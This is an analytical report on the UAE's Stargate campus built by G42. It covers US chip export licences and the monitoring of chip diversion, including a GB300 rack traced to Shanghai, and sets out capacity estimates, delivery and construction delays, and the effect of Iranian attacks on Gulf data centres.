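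The most ambitious part of the plan is what Helberg called "cryptographic tracking". He told the committee that G42 would "track every token on their cluster", according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. If he meant language-model tokens, the system would record how much text each customer's models processed. Neither he nor G42 has published a design.

Cryptography can make such a record hard to alter. In one common method, software signs each entry and includes in it a short digest of the previous entry. If somebody later deletes or changes an entry, the digests no longer match. This protects entries after they are written, but it cannot establish that they were true. If a customer registered under a false name, for example, the log would contain that name and the digests would still match.

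A token count also doesn't show what the text is about, so a thousand tokens of recipes would look the same as a thousand tokens of weapons research. G42 could learn more by recording the text itself, but it would then be collecting its customers' secrets and possibly showing them to a foreign government, which few banks or ministries would accept.

When Helberg praised the framework, G42 had announced only its "intent to develop and implement" it. A month later, according to the State Department, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. The embassy's page describes a pilot that gives US partners a real-time view of the chips, but it does not give a starting date or name the American agency that receives the data. It is therefore unclear whether the system was running when chips reached the UAE in May 2026.

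It is also unclear how voluntary the monitoring is. The Next Web describes it as the second of three concessions that G42 made to keep buying American chips, and says G42 was building it to Washington's specification. Both accounts could be right, since G42 needs the US government's permission and so has good reason to volunteer. If the monitoring is purely voluntary, G42 could abandon it without breaking its licence, unless BIS has made it one of the unpublished conditions.

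American and Emirati officials agreed at an interagency working group meeting on 26 March 2026 to "deepen technical exchanges" on applying export controls and screening investments, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The State Department said afterwards that the UAE would continue to have access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance". "Demonstrable" suggests that G42 has to produce evidence, though the department did not specify what kind or who would judge it.

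The working group could be useful if it lets officials raise a suspicion before it becomes a dispute over licences. Helberg told Congress that the UAE had worked to address concerns about transactions involving China when Washington raised them. But someone has to notice a suspicious transaction before officials can raise it.

### The GB300 rack recorded in Shanghai

In late November 2026, a case in Shanghai raised doubts about how well licences work. It involved the same model of rack that G42 had permission to buy, though it had no reported connection with G42 or the UAE.

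On 27 November, Bloomberg reported that Chinese loan documents listed a GB300 rack at a data centre in Shanghai. Its reporters traced the serial number to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers. A Chinese company had reportedly pledged the rack as security for a loan of about $14 million, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

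Three days later Gigabyte said that it had matched the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), however, reports that the company was still investigating whether the rack in China was the one it had shipped. Gigabyte called the rack a sample and said it had obtained the necessary export licence before shipping, Voltgrid News reported, but it has not published the licence. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment, a GB300 rack weighing more than 1.5 tonnes, had reached Shanghai.

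Gigabyte said it required customers to promise in writing that they would not divert its servers. It also told them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities. But Gigabyte cannot tell from a promise where a rack goes next. It said neither American officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it. Journalists found the rack through a loan record about a year after it left the factory. Gigabyte now plans to check its customers' origins and shareholders.

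Even counting chips can be hard. Megaspeed is a Singapore company whose former controller has links to the Shanghai data centre. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that customs data show Megaspeed importing more than 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025, while Nvidia's records list about 86,000. The gap is larger than G42's original allowance of 35,000 chips. The two figures may cover different things, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Nvidia said its checks had found no sign of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had shipped Nvidia equipment to the Shanghai site. The US government still blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026 over the risk of diversion.

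If Gigabyte's account is correct, a licence and a written promise were not enough to keep one rack in the country named in the licence. This is a reason to distrust paperwork in general, but it reveals little about G42's conduct. G42 is meant to keep its chips at known sites, under inspection and with American companies working nearby, so a missing rack would be easier to notice there than at an unnamed customer that had bought a sample. The case also strengthens the argument for location checks. If a server had contacted the rack every day, anyone reading the results would have seen when the rack stopped responding or began to respond from farther away.

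Nvidia reportedly responded to new US controls by halting AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). The UAE was not among the countries named.

### Computing rented to Chinese users

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported that critics of the UAE sales also fear G42's computing power could end up rented to China, even if the chips stay in the UAE. Evidence of this would be in G42's customer records and logs, and probably not in serial numbers in a Chinese loan file. American officials would therefore depend on G42's honesty and on their own ability to check it.

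The critics' distrust partly reflects older allegations. According to a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 and Mattone recounts, G42 had passed technology to Huawei that later helped improve two Chinese missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". If the assessment was accurate, it gives officials a reason not to rely on G42's assurances alone. It is not evidence that G42 would rent computing to Chinese customers now, because it predates G42's removal of Chinese equipment and concerns a transfer of technology.

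G42's answer to these worries is essentially the RTE and the monitoring it plans to add. In July 2026, when the US government let it buy chips without individual licences, G42 said it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards". Exporters selling to G42 must still follow American rules on prohibited users and uses. Asked in February about G42's former ties to China, Helberg said that to the best of his knowledge the company had cut them, and that the US government had done "a very thorough due diligence", according to MEXC.

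None of that directly tests whether a Chinese customer could hide its identity and rent G42's chips. An independent auditor could test this by trying to open accounts through front companies, then publish how many G42 caught.

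## How much computing the licensed chips provide, and for whom

The 35,000 Nvidia chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 486 racks and draw about 68 megawatts, a third of the power planned for the campus's first phase. American companies will probably bring most of the other chips under their own licences. G42 and its partners mainly want to sell inference in the UAE and the surrounding region. Xiao says demand for inference already exceeds supply, but it is less clear how many foreign customers will buy it from Abu Dhabi.

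### The three suppliers' chips

Nvidia's GB300 rack is the most versatile product on G42's list. Software can divide one large model among the rack's 72 linked AI chips. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of almost 21 terabytes. The rack can train a model or run one far too large for a single chip.

A GB300 chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly two and a half times as many as an H100. By that measure, G42's 35,000 chips provide as much computing as about 88,000 H100s. That is well above the basic allowance of 50,000 that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set for the whole UAE over three years.

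Cerebras designed its chip to answer individual users quickly. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all or much of the model from memory. A model of 70 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, the predecessor of the chip in the GB300, can read about 8 terabytes a second, so it would need about 17.5 milliseconds to read the whole model once. That limits the chip to about 57 tokens a second for one user.

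Operators can use each reading of the model to answer many users' requests at once, which raises the chip's total output but doesn't speed up any single answer. They can also split the model between chips so that each reads only its own part, but the chips then lose time exchanging results.

Cerebras reduces that delay by putting the memory on the same disc of silicon, or wafer, as the processor. According to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the processor has 900,000 cores and can read from its memory at 21 petabytes a second, 2,625 times the rate of a B200. But the memory holds only 44 gigabytes, so the 140-gigabyte model would need at least four wafers.

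Cerebras claims its systems answer up to 15 times faster than leading systems built on graphics chips when running open-source models. That figure is a best case, and the company was trying to attract investors. The design best suits work in which a person is waiting, such as voice conversations or help with writing software. It is hard to manufacture because a wafer is likely to have some defects. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* notes that the company includes plenty of spare cores and memory cells to make up for them.

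AMD's Instinct accelerators are more like Nvidia's chips, since both descend from graphics processors and have separate memory beside the processor. Each chip in the MI350 generation has 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as a GB300 chip. AMD's main disadvantage is software, because many developers have written their programs for Nvidia's system, CUDA. This matters less for inference, since an operator can adapt a few popular models to AMD's chips and then run them for months.

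Reddy's account of the January interview doesn't specify which AMD and Cerebras chips G42's licences cover, or how many, so it is impossible to say how many megawatts the chips would add.

### G42 as an investor in Cerebras and its customer

After investing in Cerebras in 2021, G42 agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million, according to EnterpriseAM. That made Cerebras's first attempt to go public, in 2024, politically awkward. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American companies for security risks, investigated whether G42's ties to Chinese technology companies could help China get advanced chips. It cleared the investment after Cerebras converted G42's stake into non-voting shares with no influence over the board, EnterpriseAM reported.

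Cerebras depended on G42 for sales as well as investment. In 2024, G42 accounted for 85% of Cerebras's $290 million revenue, or about $247 million. Cerebras still depended on Abu Dhabi in 2025, when two customers there provided about $439 million of its $510 million revenue. G42's share fell to 24%, about $122 million, but Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which accounting rules treat as a related party of G42, provided another 62%.

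Cerebras has since won much larger American customers. In January 2026 it announced a contract worth more than $20 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing, and in March it signed preliminary terms with Amazon's cloud business. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras's shares rose 17% in November on revenue growth and a deal with Microsoft. G42 now has to compete with these companies for Cerebras's machines.

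Xiao showed the Cerebras wafer at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026. *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that G42 plans to install it across the campus and describes it as "co-developed" by G42 and Cerebras. Cerebras presents the chip as its own invention, and the company delivered its first wafer-based systems in 2020, a year before G42 invested. G42 may have helped as an early customer, which is different from designing the chip.

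### Converting chips into racks and megawatts

The best available estimate of the GB300's power use comes from the analysis firm TrendForce. It estimated that one 72-chip server, which fills a rack, uses about 140 kilowatts, according to a Reuters report carried by Gulf Today in May 2025. That is about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rack's other equipment.

At 140 kilowatts per rack, the first phase's 200 megawatts could power about 1,429 racks. With 72 chips in each, they would hold about 103,000 chips. Reuters rounded these figures to 1,400 servers and 100,000 chips. G42's 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks, which draw about 68 megawatts, or 34% of the first phase's power.

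This calculation assumes that all 200 megawatts reach the racks. If the figure also has to cover cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment, it will power fewer racks. If, for illustration, these add a quarter to the racks' own consumption, 160 megawatts would be left for the racks, enough for 1,143 of them and about 82,000 chips. G42's 35,000 chips would then need 85 megawatts in total, or 43% of the first phase.

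| Power | GB300 chips if all power reaches the racks | GB300 chips with the allowance for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW (first phase) | 103,000 | 82,000 |
| 1,000 MW (all of Stargate UAE) | 514,000 | 411,000 |
| 5,000 MW (whole campus) | 2.57 million | 2.06 million |

The calculation that excludes cooling is probably more accurate for the first phase, because Telecompaper says the first two buildings provide 200 megawatts of "computing capacity". But Khazna may be counting all the power supplied to the buildings.

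Stargate UAE's first phase is large, but the largest AI data centres operating in the United States in 2026 were approaching a gigawatt, about five times as much. Stargate UAE would be comparable in size only when all of it was running. Humain, the Saudi company that received the same chip allowance as G42, is a closer regional comparison. During the Davos meeting in January, it announced $1.2 billion of financing for up to 250 megawatts, according to Semafor's *AI dominates Gulf deals in Davos*.

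### Whether the quota would cover the building plan

Xiao told the Dubai summit that by summer 2026 the UAE would be able to add 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter, or 800 to 2,000 megawatts a year. Filling that capacity with GB300s would take about 410,000 to 1.03 million chips a year. The May 2025 agreement reportedly let the whole country import 500,000 a year.

The quota would therefore cover the slower rate but less than half of the faster one. The 500,000 GB300s would fill 6,944 racks and draw about 972 megawatts, enough for 243 megawatts of new capacity a quarter. The cooling allowance raises this to about 304 megawatts, still far below the faster rate of 500. Other data centres in the UAE, including Microsoft's, would also need part of the quota.

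G42's own share was a much tighter limit. Its reported 100,000 chips a year would use about 194 megawatts, less than Xiao planned to add in a single quarter. Under those terms, G42 could build the campus at the speed he described only if American companies supplied most of the chips.

Newer chips could change the result. A quota that counts chips allows more megawatts if each new chip draws more power, while a quota measured in computing power allows fewer chips as they get faster. The reports describe the 500,000 as a number of chips, but the November approval used the word "equivalent", so the US government might have counted each newer chip as more than one GB300 and allowed G42 fewer of them.

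### Whose chips will fill the first phase

Semafor reported in November 2025 that G42 had secured the Nvidia chips it needed for the first phase. This is puzzling, because 35,000 chips would leave about two-thirds of the 200 megawatts unused. The remaining power could run another 68,000 GB300s, or about 47,000 with the allowance for cooling.

American companies will most likely supply the difference. Four-fifths of the reported annual quota was for them, and some, including Oracle and Microsoft, already had export licences. Oracle has a reason to bring chips to Stargate UAE because it is one of the site's operators. Semafor may have meant only that G42 had secured its own part of the first phase.

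The roles of the other two companies are less certain. OpenAI might not need its own licence if it runs its models on machines Oracle has imported. Microsoft has separate data centres in the UAE, so its licensed chips may never go to the campus. The partners' launch announcement on mohamedbinzayed.ae names the builder, the operators and the supplier, but not the owner of the chips.

The number 35,000 is also somewhat ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two AI chips with one ordinary processor, and a rack contains 36 of these modules. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, G42 could buy 70,000 AI chips. These would fill 972 racks and draw 136 megawatts, or 170 megawatts with cooling, much closer to filling the first phase. However, news reports have treated the number as a count of single chips, which is the more natural reading of the approval.

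AMD and Cerebras chips could fill some of the remaining space, but only if G42's licences for them are separate from the 35,000.

### Who will use the capacity

OpenAI and Oracle will be the most important users of Stargate UAE, since they are due to run it. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said at the launch that the cluster would let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect its data to the most advanced models. Semafor reported that G42 plans to use its own 35,000 chips to process data for hyperscalers, developers of AI agents, and customers in energy, health care and geospatial analytics.

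How G42 makes money depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns them, it can sell computing time or model output and keep the profit, but it loses money when the chips are idle. If Oracle owns them and G42 provides the building and power, G42's income is more like rent. That income is safer as long as Oracle stays, but G42 benefits less if the price of inference rises.

The UAE government is likely to be one of the steadier customers. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering government services, energy and investment.

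Some of this demand comes from the state that is paying for the campus. Lee also reported that funds in the region were discussing investing in OpenAI as part of a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. If Abu Dhabi's funds invest and OpenAI then pays for capacity in Abu Dhabi, part of the campus's revenue will originally have been Emirati money. The computing would still be useful, but the payments would be weaker evidence of outside demand than sales to a bank in India or a hospital in Kenya.

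### The case for selling inference abroad

The UAE has only about 11 million people, so a 5-gigawatt campus needs customers elsewhere. According to *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026), Xiao told a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the country could export intelligence rather than energy. He has described G42 as the "keystone" of an "intelligence grid" that would bring AI to people existing providers serve poorly.

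According to Xiao, the network delay is less than 100 milliseconds for the four billion people he hopes to reach between Singapore and Milan. This is physically plausible. Singapore is about 5,900 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a signal in optical fibre needs at least 59 milliseconds to get there and back, and Milan is closer. That leaves about 40 milliseconds for the delay added by network equipment and by cables that are longer than the direct route.

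A short network delay often matters little, though. Cerebras notes that the latest models often work through a problem in many steps before they answer. If a model takes 20 seconds to write a program, its user will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second's delay in reaching a data centre in Virginia. Low delay matters more for voice conversations. For most other uses, G42 would have to compete on price or available capacity, or attract customers willing to keep their data in the UAE.

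G42's production target also depends on much more than the first phase. Attendees at the Dubai summit heard that the country's "AI factory" is meant to produce 100 trillion tokens a day, Saseendran reported. That is about 1.16 billion tokens a second, or 25,000 a day for each of the four billion people. If GB300s filled the entire campus, each chip would have to produce about 450 tokens a second. The 103,000 chips that fit in the first phase would each have to produce more than 11,000 a second, which is probably realistic only with small or very efficient models.

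Good evidence supports Xiao's claim that demand for inference exceeds supply worldwide. OpenAI has committed more than $20 billion to Cerebras, which it would hardly have done if it could easily get enough computing elsewhere. Cerebras also describes demand for data centre space as "currently very high", and cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that spending on inference will grow more than twice as fast as spending on training equipment through 2029. G42 and Cerebras both benefit if people believe demand exceeds supply, but OpenAI's contract is a real commitment.

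That contract is worth more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts, or about $27 million a megawatt over several years. At the same price, 200 megawatts would bring in roughly $5.3 billion. G42 would receive much less for any part of the site where it provided only the building, since Cerebras's price includes its chips and services.

There is much less evidence of demand in G42's chosen markets. EconoTimes found no overseas customers and no forecast of export revenue in the project's announcement, and noted that the four billion figure describes possible reach, not actual users. Many people between Singapore and Milan also have little money to spend on AI. Xiao acknowledged part of this problem in January, when he said the challenge in Africa was "commercialisation and near-term returns" and described G42's projects there as long-term bets.

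The chief executive of the Qatar Investment Authority was more cautious in Davos. He told Bloomberg that his fund would choose its AI investments more selectively because it worried about "short-term heat", according to Semafor. Cerebras warned its own investors that it signs long leases for data centres, while many inference customers are startups that pay by use or sign shorter contracts. If demand falls, the company must keep paying for space it cannot fill. G42 could similarly be left with unused buildings and chips it has already paid for, although its state backers can probably wait longer for a return.

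The campus also depends heavily on a few foreign partners, especially OpenAI. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) made the same observation about the Gulf's AI projects in general. If OpenAI reduced its plans, G42 would have to find other customers for a large part of Stargate UAE.

The war with Iran has added to the risk. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This is likely to raise costs, but it would harm an inference business less than a training business. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while inference for different users can run on separate racks in different places.

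## What arrived in 2026: chips, buildings and power

By early December 2026, Nvidia chips had reached the UAE and Khazna had finished the campus's first two buildings, but engineers were only starting to test them. The buildings were much later than Peng Xiao had forecast in January, and the chips were probably somewhat late. A war with Iran began five weeks after he spoke, and Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The war may have held up the chips, but it does not explain most of the delay to the buildings, which were only partly built three and a half months before it started.

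### The forecast against events

| Xiao's forecast, January 2026 | Due | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first batch of chips ships within a couple of months | About 22 March 2026 | The UAE's ambassador announced on 8 May that a first batch had arrived |
| Most chips come from Nvidia, with licences also for AMD and Cerebras | No date | The UAE Embassy described the delivered chips as Nvidia's |
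| The first 200 megawatts come online in the same period | About 22 March 2026 | Khazna had finished the buildings and was starting to test them |
| The campus then grows by 200 to 500 megawatts a quarter | No date | Khazna was preparing for the next phase |

The due dates are based on reading "a couple of months" as two. iTiger's *G42 CEO*, an investor feed's account of the Bloomberg interview, gives a looser phrase for the 200 megawatts, "within the next few months", but even that would not normally mean as late as December. Xiao did hedge somewhat. Aletihad quotes him as saying that in AI "nothing is ever entirely simple".

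The expected date for the 200 megawatts moved back during the year. In May the embassy expected them "very soon", according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. By 5 June they were expected before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna told Bloomberg it was still aiming for the fourth quarter, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

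These dates were later than Xiao had forecast, but they all fit the plan G42 had published before he went to Davos. In October 2025 the company said construction of the campus was "progressing steadily towards the planned 2026 delivery", according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). That schedule gave G42 until 31 December 2026.

### The delivery announced in May

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to the United States, announced on 8 May 2026 that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that "more are on the way", according to The National. He was speaking at a round table held by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

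He did not say how many chips had arrived, when they had arrived or who had received them. The embassy's website later described them as Nvidia chips. The National mentioned both CPUs (ordinary processors) and GPUs (AI chips). That would fit the GB300, which combines the two, but also other Nvidia systems. Wccftech said the chips were probably from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300, but noted that nobody had disclosed the details.

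The missing arrival date matters because Xiao forecast when the chips would ship, and Al Otaiba reported only that they had arrived. If they landed on the day he spoke, they came 47 days after a strict two-month deadline. But they could have left the supplier in March, which would fit the forecast. Emirati officials also had a reason to keep quiet about valuable cargo in March and April, when Iran was attacking the Gulf states. Al Otaiba's remarks establish only that some chips were in the country by 8 May.

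G42 is the most likely recipient. In its statement that month, the embassy mentioned the November 2025 approval, which it said was meant to enable the campus, and then immediately described the delivery. But Oracle and Microsoft also had licences to bring chips into the UAE. When the two governments announced the campus, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American companies will operate the data centres", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. An ambassador could reasonably describe a shipment to one of those companies as a delivery to the UAE.

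The batch was not the country's first advanced AI hardware, either. Core42 had announced in 2024 that it would use Nvidia H100s in the UAE, and US officials had approved H100s for a site Microsoft operated there. Al Otaiba probably meant the first chips under the May 2025 agreement, or the first for the campus.

The chips could hardly have been running on the campus in May, because its buildings were unfinished for another seven months. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, still listed the site's working capacity as zero on 18 November. The owner must have stored the chips or installed them somewhere else. Storing them would have been expensive, since AI chips lose value as faster models appear. Installing them elsewhere would have made more commercial sense, provided the licence allowed it.

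It is also unclear whether any of the other suppliers' chips had arrived by December 2026. iTiger's account of the January interview lists products from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras in the shipment, but the embassy's description of the May batch mentions only Nvidia. Cerebras had planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras*, a December 2025 report on G42's divestment from the company. That would be a fifth of the campus's first 200 megawatts.

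### Other deliveries to Abu Dhabi

Al Otaiba's statement that "more are on the way" is hard to check. The UAE Embassy's page on the partnership, updated after July 2026, still described additional shipments as on the way, without a number or date.

The most specific later report is about a different company, Aleria, an Abu Dhabi firm that builds computing systems for governments and large national companies. In March 2026, Aleria announced a major order with Nvidia. The order included 28 racks of Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB300, for the UAE, according to DC Post MEA's *Aleria to Deploy NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Each rack holds 72 AI chips, for a total of 2,016.

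The 16,000 chips in the headline of CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) are for a 25-megawatt data centre in the United States, though the order is easy to misread as a much larger delivery to Abu Dhabi. The American site is to start with 8,640 chips, which would still be more than four times as many as at the Emirati site.

Aleria told CairoScene that its systems were already operational in both countries by early August. If so, newer chips than those in G42's original approval were working in the UAE four months before the campus buildings were finished. The claim is uncertain, because the same article describes the American installation in the future tense. In March, The National's *What the UAE's mega deal with Nvidia means for its AI sovereignty* (2026) described the UAE's share as an "early delivery", which suggests that Aleria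 expected to be among the first buyers to receive chips.

Aleria may have had GB300s before Al Otaiba's first batch. In December 2025, five months before the ambassador spoke, the company said in a press release that it "deploys" GB300 systems (StorageNewsletter, *Aleria Partners with Nvidia to Accelerate the UAE’s Sovereign AI*, 2025). Companies often write about planned installations in the present tense, so the release is weak evidence that the machines had arrived. If they had, Al Otaiba's "first batch" must have referred to a particular programme and not to the whole country.

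### The first two buildings

Khazna announced at the GITEX Global technology fair on 8 December that it had finished the buildings, according to Aletihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026).

Construction took about eighteen months. Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling on 15 May 2025, which the Commerce Department described as "breaking ground". Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 9 June. A satellite image from 16 November 2025 showed two partly built structures and no clear sign of a third.

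Nagraj (2026) reported the completion in *UAE–US AI Campus*, where a photo caption calls the first phase "now complete". That is true of the construction work, but Telecompaper reported more precisely that the facility was entering commissioning, which means its operators could not yet rely on it.

Engineers commission a data center by running each transformer, pump, cooling unit and backup generator separately, then testing whether they work together. Because the halls may not yet have computers in them, engineers usually bring in load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as racks of chips would. They then cut the mains supply to check that the batteries carry the load until the generators start and that the cooling recovers before the hall overheats. If they find a fault, they repair it and test again.

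GB300 chips are liquid-cooled, so after the racks arrive, technicians have to connect each one to a cooling circuit, flush out dirt and check for leaks. They also have to wire thousands of network links and run the chips under heavy load for days to find defective ones. At a large site, they can do this hall by hall, so the first users can start while engineers are still testing the other halls.

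Khazna had 23 days left after its announcement to meet its fourth-quarter target. It could plausibly put one hall into service in that time. Having all 200 megawatts serving users is much less likely, because that would take about 100,000 GB300s, nearly three times G42's original allowance. Epoch AI had projected that both buildings would be operational on 1 December, but it based that date on a year-old image and Khazna's progress elsewhere.

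Delay is costly once the site is built and equipped. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. If the owners spread that evenly over five years, for illustration, each idle month would cost them about $127 million.

The embassy's page gives a much higher figure, describing the "first 500-megawatts coming online in 2026", although the embassy's own statement in May referred to 200 megawatts. The page does not explain the difference. Each of the two buildings provides 100 megawatts, so 500 would need three more. If Khazna had started those the day after the November 2025 image and built them as fast as the first pair, they would have been ready around May 2027. The embassy may have counted other data centres in the country or confused two stages of the plan. Khazna's figure of 200 megawatts is more reliable because it matches the capacity of the two buildings.

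Xiao's quarterly growth rate also looks difficult to reach soon, because Telecompaper reported in December that contractors were only mobilising for the next phase. If those buildings also take eighteen months, they will open in mid-2028. Quarterly growth would be possible after that if Khazna started new pairs of buildings every three months, but the gap before the second instalment would still be about six quarters. The gap could be shorter if work began unnoticed after the last satellite image.

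Epoch AI expects the whole 1-gigawatt cluster to be running in January 2028. In its most optimistic case, eight more buildings started together in December 2025. After the December 2026 news, that case looks wrong and the January 2028 estimate looks too early. In October 2025, G42 forecast that the full gigawatt would take three years. Finishing in October 2028 is still feasible if Khazna builds most of the remaining halls at the same time.

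### Why the chips and buildings came late

G42 has not publicly acknowledged a delay. It told Reuters in September that work on the campus was progressing as planned, so any account of the causes is partly inference.

The best evidence is about construction. Epoch AI compared the campus with a similar 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, a smaller emirate north-east of Dubai. In November 2025 the campus buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman centre, though they were going up faster. According to Nagraj, Khazna was about to deliver the Ajman centre only in December 2026. For Xiao's forecast to come true, the campus would have had to open about nine months before the Ajman centre, despite having been behind it in November 2025.

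Epoch AI found that the Ajman centre was more than a year late. Its original date must therefore have passed before the war began, so Khazna had missed a deadline by several months in peacetime. The two sites may have had different problems, but a long delay at the more advanced one was a reason to be cautious about any promise for the other.

Xiao's reason for forecasting March is still unclear. Even if "online" meant only that the buildings would be ready for equipment, Khazna did not announce their completion until December. Xiao may have been repeating an internal target that his builders already doubted.

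Less is known about the supply of chips. No American official has said that Washington held up the first shipment, and Nvidia has not said that it ran short. The order of events suggests that security talks affected the timing. G42 announced its planned monitoring system in late February, US and Emirati officials met to discuss export controls in late March, and the ambassador reported the delivery six weeks later. But the talks may have run alongside the shipment without delaying it.

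G42 also had little reason to hurry the chips once it knew the buildings would be late, because taking delivery in March would have meant paying for equipment it could not yet install on the campus. This is speculation, though it fits what is known of the site. Late chips could not have delayed the buildings, since Khazna can finish and test an empty hall.

The war's effect on the timetable is partly documented. Al-Eqtisadiah, citing Bloomberg, reported that the companies building the campus kept working when the fighting was at its worst and took measures to protect workers, according to people familiar with the work. Nobody has published how many working days they lost. Reuters also reported changes to the first phase to protect it from air attack, which could have added work.

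The war can only partly explain the missed March target, because it began on 28 February, just 22 days before the two months were up. To have 200 megawatts online on 22 March, Khazna would have needed to be well into commissioning when the war began, but it did not reach that stage until December. The war could account for some of the time lost between spring and winter.

It is more plausible that the war delayed the chips. They were due to be shipped in February or March, when attacks could have closed airspace, raised insurance prices or made a supplier reluctant to send expensive racks to Abu Dhabi. No supplier or official has said that any of this happened.

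### Attacks on Gulf data centres

Iran responded to US and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later.

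Cloud companies normally spread each region's service across several sites, so that customers can keep working if one burns down or loses power. This protects customers better from accidents than from an enemy who can hit several sites in the same month. The long disruption also shows that repairing a damaged data centre can take much longer than clearing up after a strike.

The risk continued after March. Al-Eqtisadiah reported on 5 September that satellite images in July had shown damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, after Iran announced that it had targeted both with missiles. Iran and the United States exchanged strikes again shortly before the report appeared.

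Iran also named the Abu Dhabi project as a target. In April its armed forces released a video with a purported map of the Stargate UAE site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, hosts US troops, and Iran attacked it during the war.

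Air defences that protect American forces at the nearby base may cover some of the surrounding area, but missiles aimed at the base may miss and hit the campus. The Reuters report describes a threat to the campus but does not mention a strike on it.

### The reported redesign

On 11 September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising the plan for the campus. It spoke to six people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country rather than a single ten-square-mile site.

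The planned protections include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as information the military uses, inside mountains. Abu Dhabi is mostly flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and north-east of the country, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah.

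This is compatible with Khazna's steady progress on the original site because the two mostly concern different parts of the project. Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, which it prices at $30 billion. Two of its sources expected construction of that phase to continue, with changes to protect it from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts would probably be built elsewhere. Khazna's two buildings are in the first phase, and work on them was too far along for moving them to make sense.

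G42 did not confirm the report or rule it out, saying that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" in line with the security and resilience expected of such infrastructure. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing. The sources agree well enough to show that officials were seriously considering dispersal, though they may not yet have decided on it.

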